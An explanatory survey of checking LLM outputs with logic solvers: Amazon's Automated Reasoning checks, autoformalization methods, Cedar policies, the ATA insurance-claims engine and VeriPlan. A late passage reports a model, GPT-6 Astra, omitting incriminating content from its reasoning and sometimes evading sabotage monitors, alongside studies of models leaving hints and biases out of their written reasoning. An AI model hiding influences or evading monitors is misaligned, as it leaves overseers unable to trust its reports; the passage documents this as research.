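A VALID verdict also covers only the parts of the text that the models translated. AWS gives the example of a student who claims they can hand in homework late because they have a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for fake notes, the service may return VALID. It will probably list "fake doctor's note" as untranslated, but this helps only if the company's software reads that list.

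The solver is most useful when several conditions interact. An and colleagues describe a park where a senior with $35.40 wants to enter in the low season. With the 40% senior discount, the ticket costs $35.75 including tax. Buying credits reduces the discount to 25%, but each dollar of credit costs only 60 cents, so the total falls to $35.34. Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, accepted a chatbot's answer that the money wasn't enough, while the solver found the combination with credits.

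### What 99% soundness means

AWS promises a great deal in its announcements. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024) offers "verifiable proof" that a response is accurate, and AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) offers "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that responses follow a company's rules. The paper's claim of more than 99% soundness is narrower. An and colleagues define soundness as

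1 − (wrong answers approved) / (all answers checked)

Unlike soundness in logic, this measure allows exceptions, and a service that approved nothing would score 100%.

To test the service, An and colleagues started with ConditionalQA, a public set of questions about policy documents. They made wrong answers by removing conditions, reversing claims or combining contradictory ones. The resulting test set had 377 correct answers and 186 that the service should not approve, and they checked each one three times. Nobody had reviewed the rules that the service drafted from the documents.

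| System | Soundness | Approvals that were right | Correct answers approved (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations must agree | 99.4% | 94.4% | 14.9% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 98.4% | 92.2% | 28.0% |
| Language-model judge, three votes must agree | 98.2% | 92.4% | 32.4% |
| Language-model judge with extended thinking | 97.1% | 92.7% | 55.0% |

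With three translations, the service approved 179 answers, of which 10 (about one in 18) were wrong. It also withheld approval from 962 of 1,131 correct answers. Of all its decisions, 42.4% were right, so its 99.4% soundness is not a measure of accuracy. Soundness also depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. The service approved 1.8% of the wrong answers, so its soundness would be 98.2% with a chatbot that was always wrong.

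With only one translation, the service did about as well as the judge with three votes. The solver alone therefore gave the service no clear advantage in this test, although reviewed rules might have given it one.

An and colleagues consider the low recall acceptable because a company can have the chatbot revise an unapproved answer or pass the question to a person. On reviewed policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of VALID answers from 9% to 46%. Revising an answer until a checker approves it could also produce wrong answers that the checker misses. Their test of this included 14 questions that the documents don't answer. After up to ten revisions, the service approved one answer to these questions, while four other methods each approved 9 to 14. The sample is small, but the result supports using the stricter check.

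Amazon's researchers made nearly all of these measurements themselves, and outsiders can't repeat the test because the extended test set hasn't been published. The researchers acknowledge that their artificial errors may not resemble the mistakes chatbots make. They also say that organizations in education, finance and logistics have adopted the service, but report no results from them. *VERAFI* (2025) describes a financial agent that uses Amazon's method to write rules, but puts the rules in the agent's instructions instead of checking its answers against them. Winston and colleagues come closer to an outside test. They show that the tool's translations can need correction by hand, but they don't measure how reliable its verdicts are.

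### How a wrong rule produces a VALID verdict

A formalization is faithful if it means the same as the text it translates. The solver can't test this because the text isn't part of its input, just as Lean can't detect a misstated theorem. Only some errors of this kind trigger a warning.

Suppose the handbook requires more than 12 months of *continuous* employment. The policy has one variable for continuous months and another for total months, and the drafted rule uses the total. An employee who left after two years and came back three months ago has 3 continuous months and 27 in total. The language models translate both numbers correctly, but the rule uses the 27, so the verdict is VALID even though the employee doesn't meet the handbook's requirement.

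The draft can also leave out an exception, such as a later chapter's exclusion of employees on fixed-term contracts. A full-time employee with such a contract and 18 months' tenure would then get a VALID verdict too. If the policy had no variable for contract type, the service could at least list the contract as untranslated. But if another rule, such as one about pensions, already uses one, the service translates the whole question and gives no warning.

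An and colleagues had trouble with exceptions when they formalized Ryanair's refund policy. The policy first says that passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated get no refund, and lists special cases much later. The draft formalization contained this broad rule without its exceptions, along with a rule that passengers who were denied boarding do get a refund. The two rules contradict each other when someone is denied boarding on a flight that operated.

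If the rules and premises can't all be true, adding the opposite of any claim still gives a contradiction, so the solver could "prove" anything, including both that the passenger gets a refund and that the passenger doesn't. Amazon's service prevents this by first testing whether the premises fit the rules. In this case, it returned IMPOSSIBLE and identified the two rules responsible.

However, this test can miss the same kind of conflict. Suppose one leave rule makes every full-time employee with more than 12 months' tenure eligible, and another makes everyone on probation ineligible. A full-time employee with 18 months' tenure is on probation again after changing departments, but doesn't mention it. The solver deduces from the first rule that she is eligible, and then from the second that she is not on probation. It has deduced a false fact from a faulty rule, and the verdict on her eligibility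 is VALID. The verdict should be SATISFIABLE, because her eligibility depends on whether she is on probation.

Rules can also be vacuous, meaning their conditions are always or never true. If a draft states that the employee is eligible, with no "if" part, the check marks a "yes" answer VALID even for someone with 3 months' tenure. AWS warns users about such statements. If a rule requires tenure of both less than 6 months and more than 12 months, it never applies. A solver can find both problems, but it can't find a condition that is only sometimes true and misstates the policy.

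Human review helps. An and colleagues tested the Ryanair policy on 44 correct and 18 wrong answers. Before review, the service approved 11 of the correct answers and 2 of the wrong ones. After several person-hours of corrections, it approved 20 of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones. With only 18 wrong answers, though, this result is consistent with a true rate of wrong approvals as high as 15%. Also, only about a third of the test answers were new to the reviewers.

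### Why three translations can share an error

The service has three language models translate each exchange into logic, and by default all three must agree. A solver checks agreement by comparing the translations' meanings, so their wording can differ. A translation supports a premise P and a claim C if it implies "if P, then C" and doesn't rule out P. Without the second condition, a translation that ruled out P would support any claim, because "if P, then C" is true whenever P is false.

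If each translation is wrong with probability 0.1 and the errors are independent, all three are wrong with probability 0.1³ = 0.001. The chance of an undetected error is even lower, because the three would also have to be wrong in the same way. But if all the errors have the same cause, such as an ambiguous phrase that every model mistranslates, all three are wrong with probability 0.1.

Reality is probably somewhere in between. Suppose half of each model's errors come from a shared cause, which therefore affects 5% of exchanges. In the remaining 95%, each model is wrong with probability 0.05/0.95 ≈ 0.053. All three are then wrong with probability

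0.05 + 0.95 · 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501

which is about 50 times as high as with independent errors.

Amazon's test also suggests that errors in different translations share causes. With one translation, the service approved 4.8% of the wrong answers. When three translations had to agree, it approved 1.8%, far more than the roughly 0.01% expected if they failed independently. Some of those approvals probably come from mistakes in the unreviewed rules, which translating the question more times can't correct. Requiring agreement also nearly halved recall, and a check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average.

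### Testing what a formula means

Measuring faithfulness by comparing each formula with a correct one is difficult because the supposedly correct formulas are often unreliable. *NeuroSTAR* (2026), which compares several models' translations into temporal logic, found so many ambiguities and inconsistencies in existing benchmarks that it removed 48.43% of the data. Its main difficulty with driving laws was that the available vocabulary lacked concepts the laws needed.

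*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) describes a way to check formalizations without a reference formula. A language model formalizes a rule, translates the formula back into English and formalizes that English again. A solver then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, a language model identifies the first step that went wrong, and the system repairs that step and redoes the later ones.

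They tested this on 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the Parks and Wildlife Code, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. A separate, smaller language model compared each original rule with its back-translation. Rules that failed the solver's check had drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as much as those that passed. When Claude identified the faulty step, repairing only that step worked best. GPT-5.2's diagnoses were unreliable, but replacing them with Claude's, and changing nothing else, made this method the best again.

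Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that the two formulas can agree and both be wrong. This gap is serious because the second formula comes from the back-translation, not the original text. Suppose the first formula for the leave rule wrongly uses total months. The back-translation then reads "more than 12 months in total", the second formula repeats the error, and the check passes. An exception missing from the first formula is also missing from the second.

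*Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to judge the translation into logic directly. It focuses on wrong formulas that run without errors and give the same verdict as the correct one. For example, changing "more than 12 months" to "fewer than 12 months" leaves a rule that a solver can still satisfy, so a check for satisfiability alone would miss the error.

They fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter language model on 2,591 translations and 732 deliberately corrupted formulas. A solver labelled each one by checking whether it was equivalent to a reference formula. The trained model reads only the text and the proposed formula, and its score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The paper calls it a reward model, but uses the scores to choose between translations and to decide when to generate more.

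In a test on 950 translations, the model scored a randomly chosen correct translation higher than a randomly chosen wrong one 96.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some test problems also appeared in the training data, but the figure was still 95.5% without them. On a smaller set, the model reached 95.0%, compared with 57.8% for round-trip translation. Its results on unfamiliar styles of logic ranged from 64.2% to 96.4%.

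The model learned to predict whether a translation was equivalent to a reference formula, which may itself be a wrong translation of the text. Singh and colleagues also asked a panel of language models what the text meant in a set of contested translations. The trained model scored 67.9% for agreement with the panel, while an ordinary language-model judge scored 77.8%. The trained model's practical benefit was also modest. A system that used its scores answered 76.8% of reasoning questions correctly, up from 65.5%, but 9.3 of those 11.3 points came from generating several translations and taking a vote.

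Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, look for formulas that bound the meaning from both sides. Suppose the handbook says only "more than 12 months of service", and a language model proposes two readings:

- A: more than 12 continuous months
- B: more than 12 months in total

A solver can confirm that anyone who satisfies A also satisfies B. It orders all the candidate rules by strength in this way, in what Acar and Goldweber call an entailment graph. A language model then answers a narrow question about each pair of neighbouring rules. For A and B, the question is whether employees who satisfy B but not A are entitled to leave. The company would have to be sure that they are before granting leave under B, so if the model doesn't confirm it, A remains the rule that is safe to enforce.

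In the other direction, everyone who is entitled to leave satisfies B, so we can safely assume B about them. We can also assume A only if the text guarantees that everyone who satisfies B also satisfies A. If it doesn't, the ambiguity affects exactly those employees who satisfy B but not A, such as the one who left and came back. The company then knows what to ask whoever wrote the handbook.

Acar and Goldweber tested the method on security requirements at AWS. Experts judged 20 cases and found that the method chose a formula that was safe to use in all of them, whereas choosing the most common formula was unsafe in 5. When the same language model judged each candidate separately, without the graph, it made an unsafe choice in 5 cases and rejected every candidate in another 6. On 152 further statements, they confirmed 3 unsafe choices by the graph method. There may be more, because they inspected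 only cases that a language model had flagged.

The safety proof assumes that the language model never wrongly confirms a step, but the 3 unsafe choices show that it sometimes does. The method also can't supply a condition that every candidate leaves out. If they all omit the exception for fixed-term contracts, a reliable model would reject them all as rules to enforce, and the only safe rule left would grant leave to nobody.

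### Cedar: rules for tool calls

For tool calls, Amazon uses a different language. Cedar is a language for access rules, which state who may do what to which resource. Amazon chose it for AgentCore Policy, which controls what agents may do on its Bedrock platform. A tool call fits Cedar's format well, with the agent or user as the "principal", the tool as the "action" and the booking as the "resource". Two of the airline's rules could look like this:

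```
permit (principal, action == Action::"cancel", resource)
when { context.hoursSinceBooking <= 24 };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"cancel", resource)
when { resource.anyFlightFlown };
```

Cedar allows a request only if at least one permit rule matches and no forbid rule does. This makes the one-way translation of the 24-hour rule harmless here, because Cedar denies late cancellations unless another rule permits them. If the facts come from the booking system, no language model has to interpret a conversation when Cedar decides. Contradictions don't make everything provable either, because a forbid rule always overrides a permit rule. But this precedence can hide a mistake. If Ryanair's broad refund rule became a forbid rule without its exceptions, Cedar would deny every refund to passengers who were denied boarding on flights that operated, and nothing would indicate a conflict.

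Someone still has to write the rules correctly. AgentCore Policy and the method in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) can both translate them from ordinary language. According to *AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026), both check the result for general faults, such as conflicts and vacuous rules, but not against a reviewed version of each requirement, a step that AutoCedar adds.

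### AutoCedar: reviewing the meaning before writing the policy

AutoCedar first has a language model turn each requirement into a small condition. A reviewer, either a person or another language model, sees the condition in plain English next to its source sentence and approves or rejects it. The system combines the approved conditions into floors, which are requests the policy must allow, and ceilings, which are limits on what it may allow. The model then writes the whole policy, and Cedar's analysis tool checks it against these bounds. If the policy allows too much or too little, the model receives that result, usually with an example, and tries again.

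The reviewer must also approve the vocabulary. In the paper's example, a musician wants to let her band download her new album. If the vocabulary records only that someone is a "band member", members of any band can download it. This is another case of a wrong variable, and Vatsa and colleagues point out that no later check can detect the error.

AutoCedar produced a passing policy for all 221 test tasks that came with ready-made floors and ceilings. This shows that the model can satisfy a given target, but not that the target is right. A better test used 200 requirements with known correct policies. AutoCedar's policy allowed exactly the right requests for 178, compared with 132 when the same model, GPT-6-Luna, wrote the policy directly. Another test used 316 requests based on documents about course registration, conference management and healthcare. AutoCedar's vocabulary could express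 270 of them, and its policies decided 268 of those correctly. Direct generation could express 253 and decided 109 correctly.

Of the 22 failures on the 200 requirements, 3 were runs that didn't finish. In the other 19, the policy passed every check, but the floors or ceilings were wrong. In 17 of these, a floor required the policy to allow something it should have denied, which is the more dangerous kind of error for access rules. The requirements were also easier than real ones, because a language model wrote them from structured specifications, so they were more explicit than most company documents. Vatsa and colleagues have not yet tested AutoCedar with human reviewers, so it is unclear how many of the wrong floors a person would have caught.

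## ATA: a rule engine makes the decision

Amazon's service checks an answer that a chatbot has already written, whereas in ATA (Autonomous Trustworthy Agents) a symbolic engine produces the answer and the language model only prepares the engine's input. Peer and Stabinger (2025) tested this design on insurance claims, where the agent must decide whether a policy covers what happened.

### From a policy and a claim to a decision

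Before any claims arrive, Gemini 2.5 Pro translates the policy into first-order logic. It defines the kinds of things the policy deals with, such as people or cars, and a predicate for each condition, such as is_relative. Every predicate has a definition in ordinary language, because policies often give common words a special meaning; one might exclude cousins from "relatives". The rules connect combinations of conditions to an outcome, such as "the policy covers this person". Experts can check the rules against the policy and correct them.

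When a claim arrives, a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, translates only the claim. It lists the people and things mentioned, then looks for facts that fit each predicate, one predicate at a time. "Alice is the sister of Bob" becomes is_sister(ALICE, BOB). The model can't add or change rules at this stage.

The engine is an automatic theorem prover such as Z3, the solver that Winston and colleagues used for the airline policy. If the rules and facts contradict the statement "the policy does not cover this claim", ATA approves the claim, and the prover returns a minimal set of rules and facts that proves the claim is covered. Otherwise ATA refuses the claim, and the prover returns a counterexample, a situation that fits all the rules and facts but in which the policy doesn't cover the claim. The prover always finishes because each claim mentions a finite number of people and things and the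 rules never introduce new ones.

### Accuracy, with and without corrected rules

Peer and Stabinger collected 130 travel claims, 240 electronics claims and 230 dental claims, with policies of 20 to 50 pages. The data are private, so outsiders can't repeat the test. In the first comparison, nobody had corrected ATA's rules:

| System | Travel | Electronics | Dental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.98% | 60.67% | 76.09% |
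| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | 65.88% | 73.13% | 91.50% |
| ATA | 72.94% | 74.00% | 88.64% |

ATA did best on travel, about as well as the reasoning model on electronics and slightly worse on dental claims. The travel score can't have been calculated from all 130 claims, though. It matches 62 out of 85, so Peer and Stabinger apparently scored only part of the set, and ATA's lead on travel is six claims.

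They then compared each rule in the travel policy with its formalization, without looking at any claims, and corrected the differences. Adding missing clauses raised accuracy by 4.71 percentage points, adding missing predicates by 4.82 and clarifying ambiguous definitions by 4.70. They also repeated the travel test with other language models:

| Language model | Model alone | ATA | ATA with corrected rules |
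|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.88% | 72.94% | 87.17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.50% | 70.59% | 83.53% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.53% | 70.24% | 80.25% |
| GPT-5 | 68.75% | 70.59% | 84.71% |

Without corrections, ATA never reached the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro working alone, but with them it beat all four models. The second comparison favours ATA, because people had clarified its rules but not the policy text that the other models read. Peer and Stabinger didn't test whether those models would also improve if their instructions included the missing clauses and clearer definitions.

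The last column also roughly shows how much accuracy depends on reading the claim. The corrected rules and the prover apparently stayed the same, yet accuracy ranged from 80% to 87%, except with the lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, where it fell to 76.19%. The differences must then come from the facts each model extracted. Peer and Stabinger don't say how many of the remaining errors came from misread facts and how many from faulty rules.

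ATA had the same accuracy each time it processed the same claims, while the reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.18 points. When Gemini reworded each travel claim in three ways, the standard deviation rose to 0.15 for ATA and 1.47 for the reasoning model. But these figures measure overall accuracy, which stays the same if one decision becomes correct and another becomes wrong. Perfect repeatability also means that if ATA misreads a claim, it will misread it again.

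Peer and Stabinger also call ATA inherently immune to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the model in the text it reads. They argue that an attacker could change the facts but not the rules or the proof. But a false fact is enough for a dishonest policyholder to get paid. They report no test with actual attacks.

### A burst pipe recorded as a flood

Suppose a home insurance policy pays for burst pipes and excludes floods, which it defines as water entering the building from outside. In simplified form, the rules are

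∀c: BurstPipe(c) → Covered(c)

∀c: Flood(c) → ¬Covered(c)

A policyholder writes, "The pipe under the sink gave way while we were on holiday, and we came home to a flooded kitchen." The language model overlooks the pipe, notices the word "flooded" and records only Flood(CLAIM). The prover can't derive that the policy covers the claim, so ATA refuses it. The insurer can also have the prover test the opposite statement, that the policy does cover the claim. This contradicts the exclusion, which gives a short derivation:

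1. The policy does not cover floods.
2. This claim is for a flood.
3. Therefore, the policy does not cover this claim.

The derivation has no logical errors, but the insurer still owes the policyholder money. The derivation fully explains how the engine applied the exclusion, but not why the model classed a broken pipe as a flood, because it starts from that classification. ATA can link each fact to its source, so the insurer could see that line 2 came from "flooded kitchen". This helps to locate the mistake, but the reason for it lies in the network. Cicero's intents had the same limit, since they showed the plan but not why the planner chose it.

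The derivation is still useful to the policyholder, who can see at once that line 2 is wrong and dispute it. A refusal that cited only the policy's section on water damage would be much harder to challenge.

If the model records both a burst pipe and a flood, the two rules conflict. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so ATA's published test would approve the claim. Amazon's service checks for such conflicts, but Peer and Stabinger describe no similar check.

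Newer models also have trouble identifying the cause of a loss. *InsClaimBench* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on 3,780 car, property and health insurance cases. Judging the event and its cause was the weakest of three stages for every model, with accuracy between 70% and 76%. Human experts scored about 98% on a sample. The models decided without a rule engine, but they also answered separate true-or-false questions similar to ATA's predicates. The highest accuracy on these was 95.48%, but no model got every answer right in more than 36.90% of cases. With about 23 questions per case and independent errors, one would expect

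0.9548²³ ≈ 0.35

so a small error rate per fact adds up quickly. Not every wrong fact changes the payout, however.

*InsClaimBench* also tested models on cases whose facts had been changed to reverse the correct verdict at one of the three stages. Even when a model had judged the original case correctly, it failed to change its verdict 29–40% of the time. A rule engine would help with this weakness. In ATA, the prover works out the verdict again from the new facts, provided that the language model records the change.

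### How much written reasoning leaves out

A language model that decides claims alone can first write out its reasoning, often called a chain of thought. It might write that it treated the damage as a flood because the policyholder described the kitchen as flooded. This written reasoning may leave out something that influenced the model's answer, whereas the prover's decision follows from the rules and facts in the derivation.

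Researchers test this by giving a model a misleading hint, such as "a Stanford professor believes the answer is C". If the model switches to C, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such hints significantly more often than other models.

Reasoning models still often omit hints that changed their answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged hints about stolen answer keys 79.4% of the time, but acknowledged hints claiming that they had given the same answer before only 35.5% of the time. These rates depend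 on the judging method. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge for these figures, while a second method that combined keyword matching with three other models gave an average of 82.6%.

Customers may see even less, because many services show them only the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. In 55.4% of them, the model's reasoning mentioned the hint but its answer did not, and in 11.8% neither mentioned it.

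*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises the possibility that a hint acts as a slight bias that builds up silently over many steps. The steps might then really lead to the answer, even though the hint influenced which steps the model took. This is a reasonable defence of the reasoning as a description of the steps, but it helps policyholders less, because they can't object to an influence they aren't told about.

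In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for influences on models' decisions about loans, jobs and university admissions that the models don't mention in their reasoning. They gave seven models pairs of applications that were meant to differ in only one respect. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, approved loans for applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than for others. When religion changed the decision, the model mentioned it in its reasoning only 12.4% of the time. In one pair, the model treated the same ratio of debt to income as a serious problem for one applicant and as acceptable for the other. Arcuschin and colleagues caution that a language model wrote the variations, so some pairs may have differed in other ways.

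In ATA, an applicant's religion could affect the decision only by changing which facts the model records. An insurer could test for this by submitting the same claim under different names and comparing the lists of facts. But Peer and Stabinger warn that ATA doesn't solve the problem of bias in reading claims. ATA's claim reader also works without extended reasoning, so it produces no explanation of why it chose "flood".

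Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 3, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. When told to carry out sabotage tasks, it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors. The model's system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decline "substantial". OpenAI stresses that its evidence comes largely from tests where it told Astra to evade monitoring. It found no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning, and it considers Astra better aligned than Sol overall.

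Astra uses looped Transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation without writing text. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all.

### An assistant that shows how it read the answer

*Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (Chalkidis, Hershcovich and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar division of labour to public services. Its prototype advises people who have been in close contact with someone infected with Covid-19, based on an 11-page Danish guideline. The rules form a graph of steps, with arrows that show which steps must come first and which become obligatory. A rule engine uses the graph to choose the next question and reach a conclusion, while a language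 model interprets the replies.

In one example, the assistant asks whether the user lives with the infected person. The user replies, "No way, it is my neighbor", and the assistant displays "No" below the reply. If that is wrong, the user can click a pencil icon to change it. The model may also infer answers to other questions from the same reply, but the user must confirm them before the engine uses them.

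Chalkidis and colleagues acknowledge that the engine can't detect a misreading if the answer has the right format. It would reject "yesterday" as a number of people, but it would accept a "yes" that should have been a "no". This makes the confirmation step very important, because it gives the person who knows the facts a chance to correct the misreading, although it doesn't explain why the model read the reply as it did.

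Despite the paper's title, Chalkidis and colleagues have not yet measured the assistant's accuracy or the quality of its explanations. They plan to test it on invented cases reviewed by case workers and to add a function that explains which steps led to a result. The prototype shows that the design can run, but not yet that it gives better advice than a language model with access to the guideline.

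An insurer could copy the confirmation step and ask, "We recorded the cause as a flood. Is that right?" The policyholder with the broken pipe would correct it. People seeking advice about Covid have little reason to lie to the assistant, but someone whose house really was flooded could falsely blame a broken pipe, so the insurer would also need evidence, such as a plumber's report.

### Readable checkpoints inside the network

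*Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (Yang, 2026) proposes putting readable symbols into the network's own computation. Before producing its output, the network would compute several intermediate values that people can read and change. For a customer's refund request, one of these values could be the refund amount. If an auditor corrected it, the network would use the new amount in everything it computed afterwards.

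Yang argues that written reasoning isn't enough, because the network produces each piece of text only after computing it. An auditor can reject the text but can't trace the error to the part of the computation that caused it. Yang also argues that tools for analysing trained networks often explain a behaviour without providing a reliable way to change it. The checkpoints would have a fixed meaning from the start, unlike the symbolic structures that McCoy and colleagues had to look for in a finished network.

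Yang proposes this design but reports no working system or test. One obstacle is finding a set of symbols broad enough for a general-purpose model. The Cyc project began writing down general knowledge in the 1980s and never achieved that breadth. Yang also deliberately leaves the computation between checkpoints unreadable, because making all of it readable would greatly reduce how much the network can represent. A checkpoint reading "cause: flood" would let the insurer see and correct the mistake, but the network's reason for choosing "flood" could remain as obscure as in ATA.

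### Labour, outdated rules and unforeseen cases

ATA's best results depended on Peer and Stabinger comparing a long policy with its formalization, rule by rule. They don't report how long this took. An insurer would need people who understand both the policy and the logic to do this work, which is easier to justify for a policy with thousands of claims a year than for one with a dozen.

It takes less preparation to have a language model write new rules for each case. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Prolog, a programming language based on logic. On a set of hard questions about airline baggage fees, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 85.8% when it wrote programs after seeing worked examples, compared with 6.2% when it answered directly. On hard tax calculations, it scored only 21.6% when writing programs, compared with 41.2% when answering directly. Writing new rules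 for each case also leaves experts with no fixed set to correct, so the same mistake can recur.

However, fixed rules go out of date. Denmark's Covid guidelines changed frequently during the pandemic, and each substantive change would have required a new version of the graph. The graphs are also hard to manage once they have more than 20 to 30 steps, according to Chalkidis and colleagues. An insurer would also have to keep its old rules, because existing contracts may still follow earlier terms. If the engine uses the wrong version, its proof will be valid but based on terms that are not in the policyholder's contract.

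Cases that nobody foresaw are harder to handle, because the formal vocabulary may have no term for what happened. *On Verifiable Legal Reasoning* (2025) describes a hybrid for tax questions that had no term for itemized deductions, so it consistently overestimated the tax when a case included them, even though the text stated them clearly. In the insurance example, a washing machine hose might burst. If BurstPipe covers only fixed pipes and no other predicate fits, the model has no way to record the burst. ATA then refuses the claim by default, even if a human claims handler would see that the policy was meant to cover it.

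Peer and Stabinger suggest sending certain claims to a person, such as those that ATA refuses or those whose proof depends on a serious injury. Reviewing every refusal would give someone a chance to notice the burst hose and the broken pipe under the sink. It would also take back some of the labour that automation was meant to save, and it would miss claims that ATA wrongly pays. If the model records a river flood as a burst pipe, ATA produces an equally valid proof and pays the claim.

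## VeriPlan: users state and adjust their own constraints

In ATA, the insurer's experts correct the rules, while a policyholder can only dispute the facts. VeriPlan, a system for planning everyday tasks, instead lets the person who needs the plan review rules drawn from their own wishes and decide how strictly each one applies (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025).

### From a wish to a rule

The user describes a task in ordinary language, and GPT-4 drafts a plan. GPT-4 also extracts the user's constraints and sorts them into six kinds, such as fixed times, order and exclusions. Each kind has a template in temporal logic, which GPT-4 fills in and then translates for a model checker, a program that examines every state a system can reach and tests whether a formula holds.

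VeriPlan then shows each rule in English. The user ticks the correct ones and can ask VeriPlan to translate the others again. A slider next to each rule sets its strictness. At 100% the rule is hard, so a plan that breaks it is invalid. Below 100% the rule is soft, so a plan that breaks it is still valid, but VeriPlan notifies the user of the violation.

The model checker reports violations to both the user and GPT-4, which gets three attempts at a valid plan. This is the loop from LLM-Modulo, except that the user decides what the critic checks.

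### One wish too many

Suppose a writer is planning a Wednesday afternoon, from 1 p.m. until dinner guests arrive at 6. The details are invented, but Lee and colleagues used a similar schedule in their study. She confirms four rules:

- Pick up the children at 4, which takes an hour.
- Cook for an hour before the guests arrive.
- Write for three hours without a break.
- Play with the children for an hour between the pickup and dinner.

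With one step per hour, the writing rule could be

F(write ∧ X write ∧ XX write)

where F means "at some point" and X means "in the next hour". The four activities need six hours, and she has five. Three attempts might look like this:

| Attempt | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–4 | 4–5 | 5–6 | Broken rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write | Write | Cook | Pick up | Play | Writing |
| 2 | Write | Write | Write | Pick up | Cook | Playing |
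| 3 | Cook | Write | Write | Pick up | Play | Writing |

She now has to give something up. If she lowers the slider for writing, the first plan becomes valid. But so does a plan with no writing at all, because the formula is either true or false, and it is false for both plans. Changing the rule to "two hours without a break" is safer, because it states the compromise she will accept.

VeriPlan tests one plan at a time and doesn't check whether all four rules can be met together. Three failures don't prove that no valid plan exists, so a user may relax a rule unnecessarily. In Lee and colleagues' example, a counsellor must take three relatives from a waiting room to a counselling room. Hospital protocol requires her to escort them one at a time, and one relative can't be left alone with either of the others. After several failed attempts, the user lowers the one-at-a-time rule to 50%.

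That wasn't necessary, because this is the puzzle of the wolf, the goat and the cabbage. The counsellor takes the difficult relative first, then takes the second and brings the difficult one back to the waiting room. She then takes the third and finally returns for the difficult one. One study participant learned from the system's suggestions that people could go back to the waiting room.

### Naming the conflict

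*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) uses a planner that can identify such conflicts. It defines a conflict as a set of goals that can't all be met, but can be if any one of them is dropped. A correction is a minimal set of goals to give up so that the rest can be met, and it must include at least one goal from every conflict. If the writer treats the pickup and the cooking as fixed, writing and playing form the only conflict, and the two corrections are to give up the three-hour block or to give up playing. Ten of VeriPlan's twelve participants wanted suggestions of this kind.

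Fouilhé and colleagues asked 131 people to plan a family's afternoon. Each of the 19 goals had a value, and participants earned a bonus for a high total value. There were 224 conflicts among the goals and 313 possible corrections. One group chose questions from a menu and received template answers. The other group could also type questions, which GPT-4.1-mini translated for the planner.

The group with the language model averaged 20.8 out of 27 and the menu group averaged 20.5, which is not a significant difference. But people rated the language-model version as significantly more helpful. In a sample of 100 questions, the model correctly identified both the type and the subject of 91. However, Fouilhé and colleagues switched off the part that turns new wishes into formulas to keep the task the same for everyone, so the study doesn't test the translation that matters most for VeriPlan.

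### Hard rules, weights and wishes without words

The planner in that study didn't know the values of the goals, because they stood for preferences known only to the person. If people can put a number on each wish, a solver can do the weighing. *Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability* (2026) has a language model translate constraints and preferences into a problem for a MaxSAT solver. Such a solver keeps all the hard rules and maximizes

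Σ wᵢ · sᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of soft rule i, and sᵢ is 1 if the plan satisfies it and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the writer gives a weight of 3 to playing, 2 to writing for at least two hours, and another 2 to writing for three hours. Two hours of writing plus playing scores 5, and three hours of writing without playing scores 4, so the solver chooses the plan with playing. If she raises the weight of the third hour above 3, it chooses three hours of writing instead. Splitting the writing goal into steps gives a plan partial credit for two hours, which a single true-or-false rule requiring three hours cannot do.

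Weighting a rule that must never be broken is dangerous, because enough minor wishes can together outweigh it. For example, four wishes with weight 3 each outweigh a safety rule with weight 10, so the safety rule needs to be a hard rule.

VeriPlan instead uses the percentages to sample which rules the model checker will test, so softer rules are less likely to be tested. If a rule's 50% setting meant a one-in-two chance of being sampled, the checker would skip the rule half the time, and the user would then get no warning if a plan broke it.

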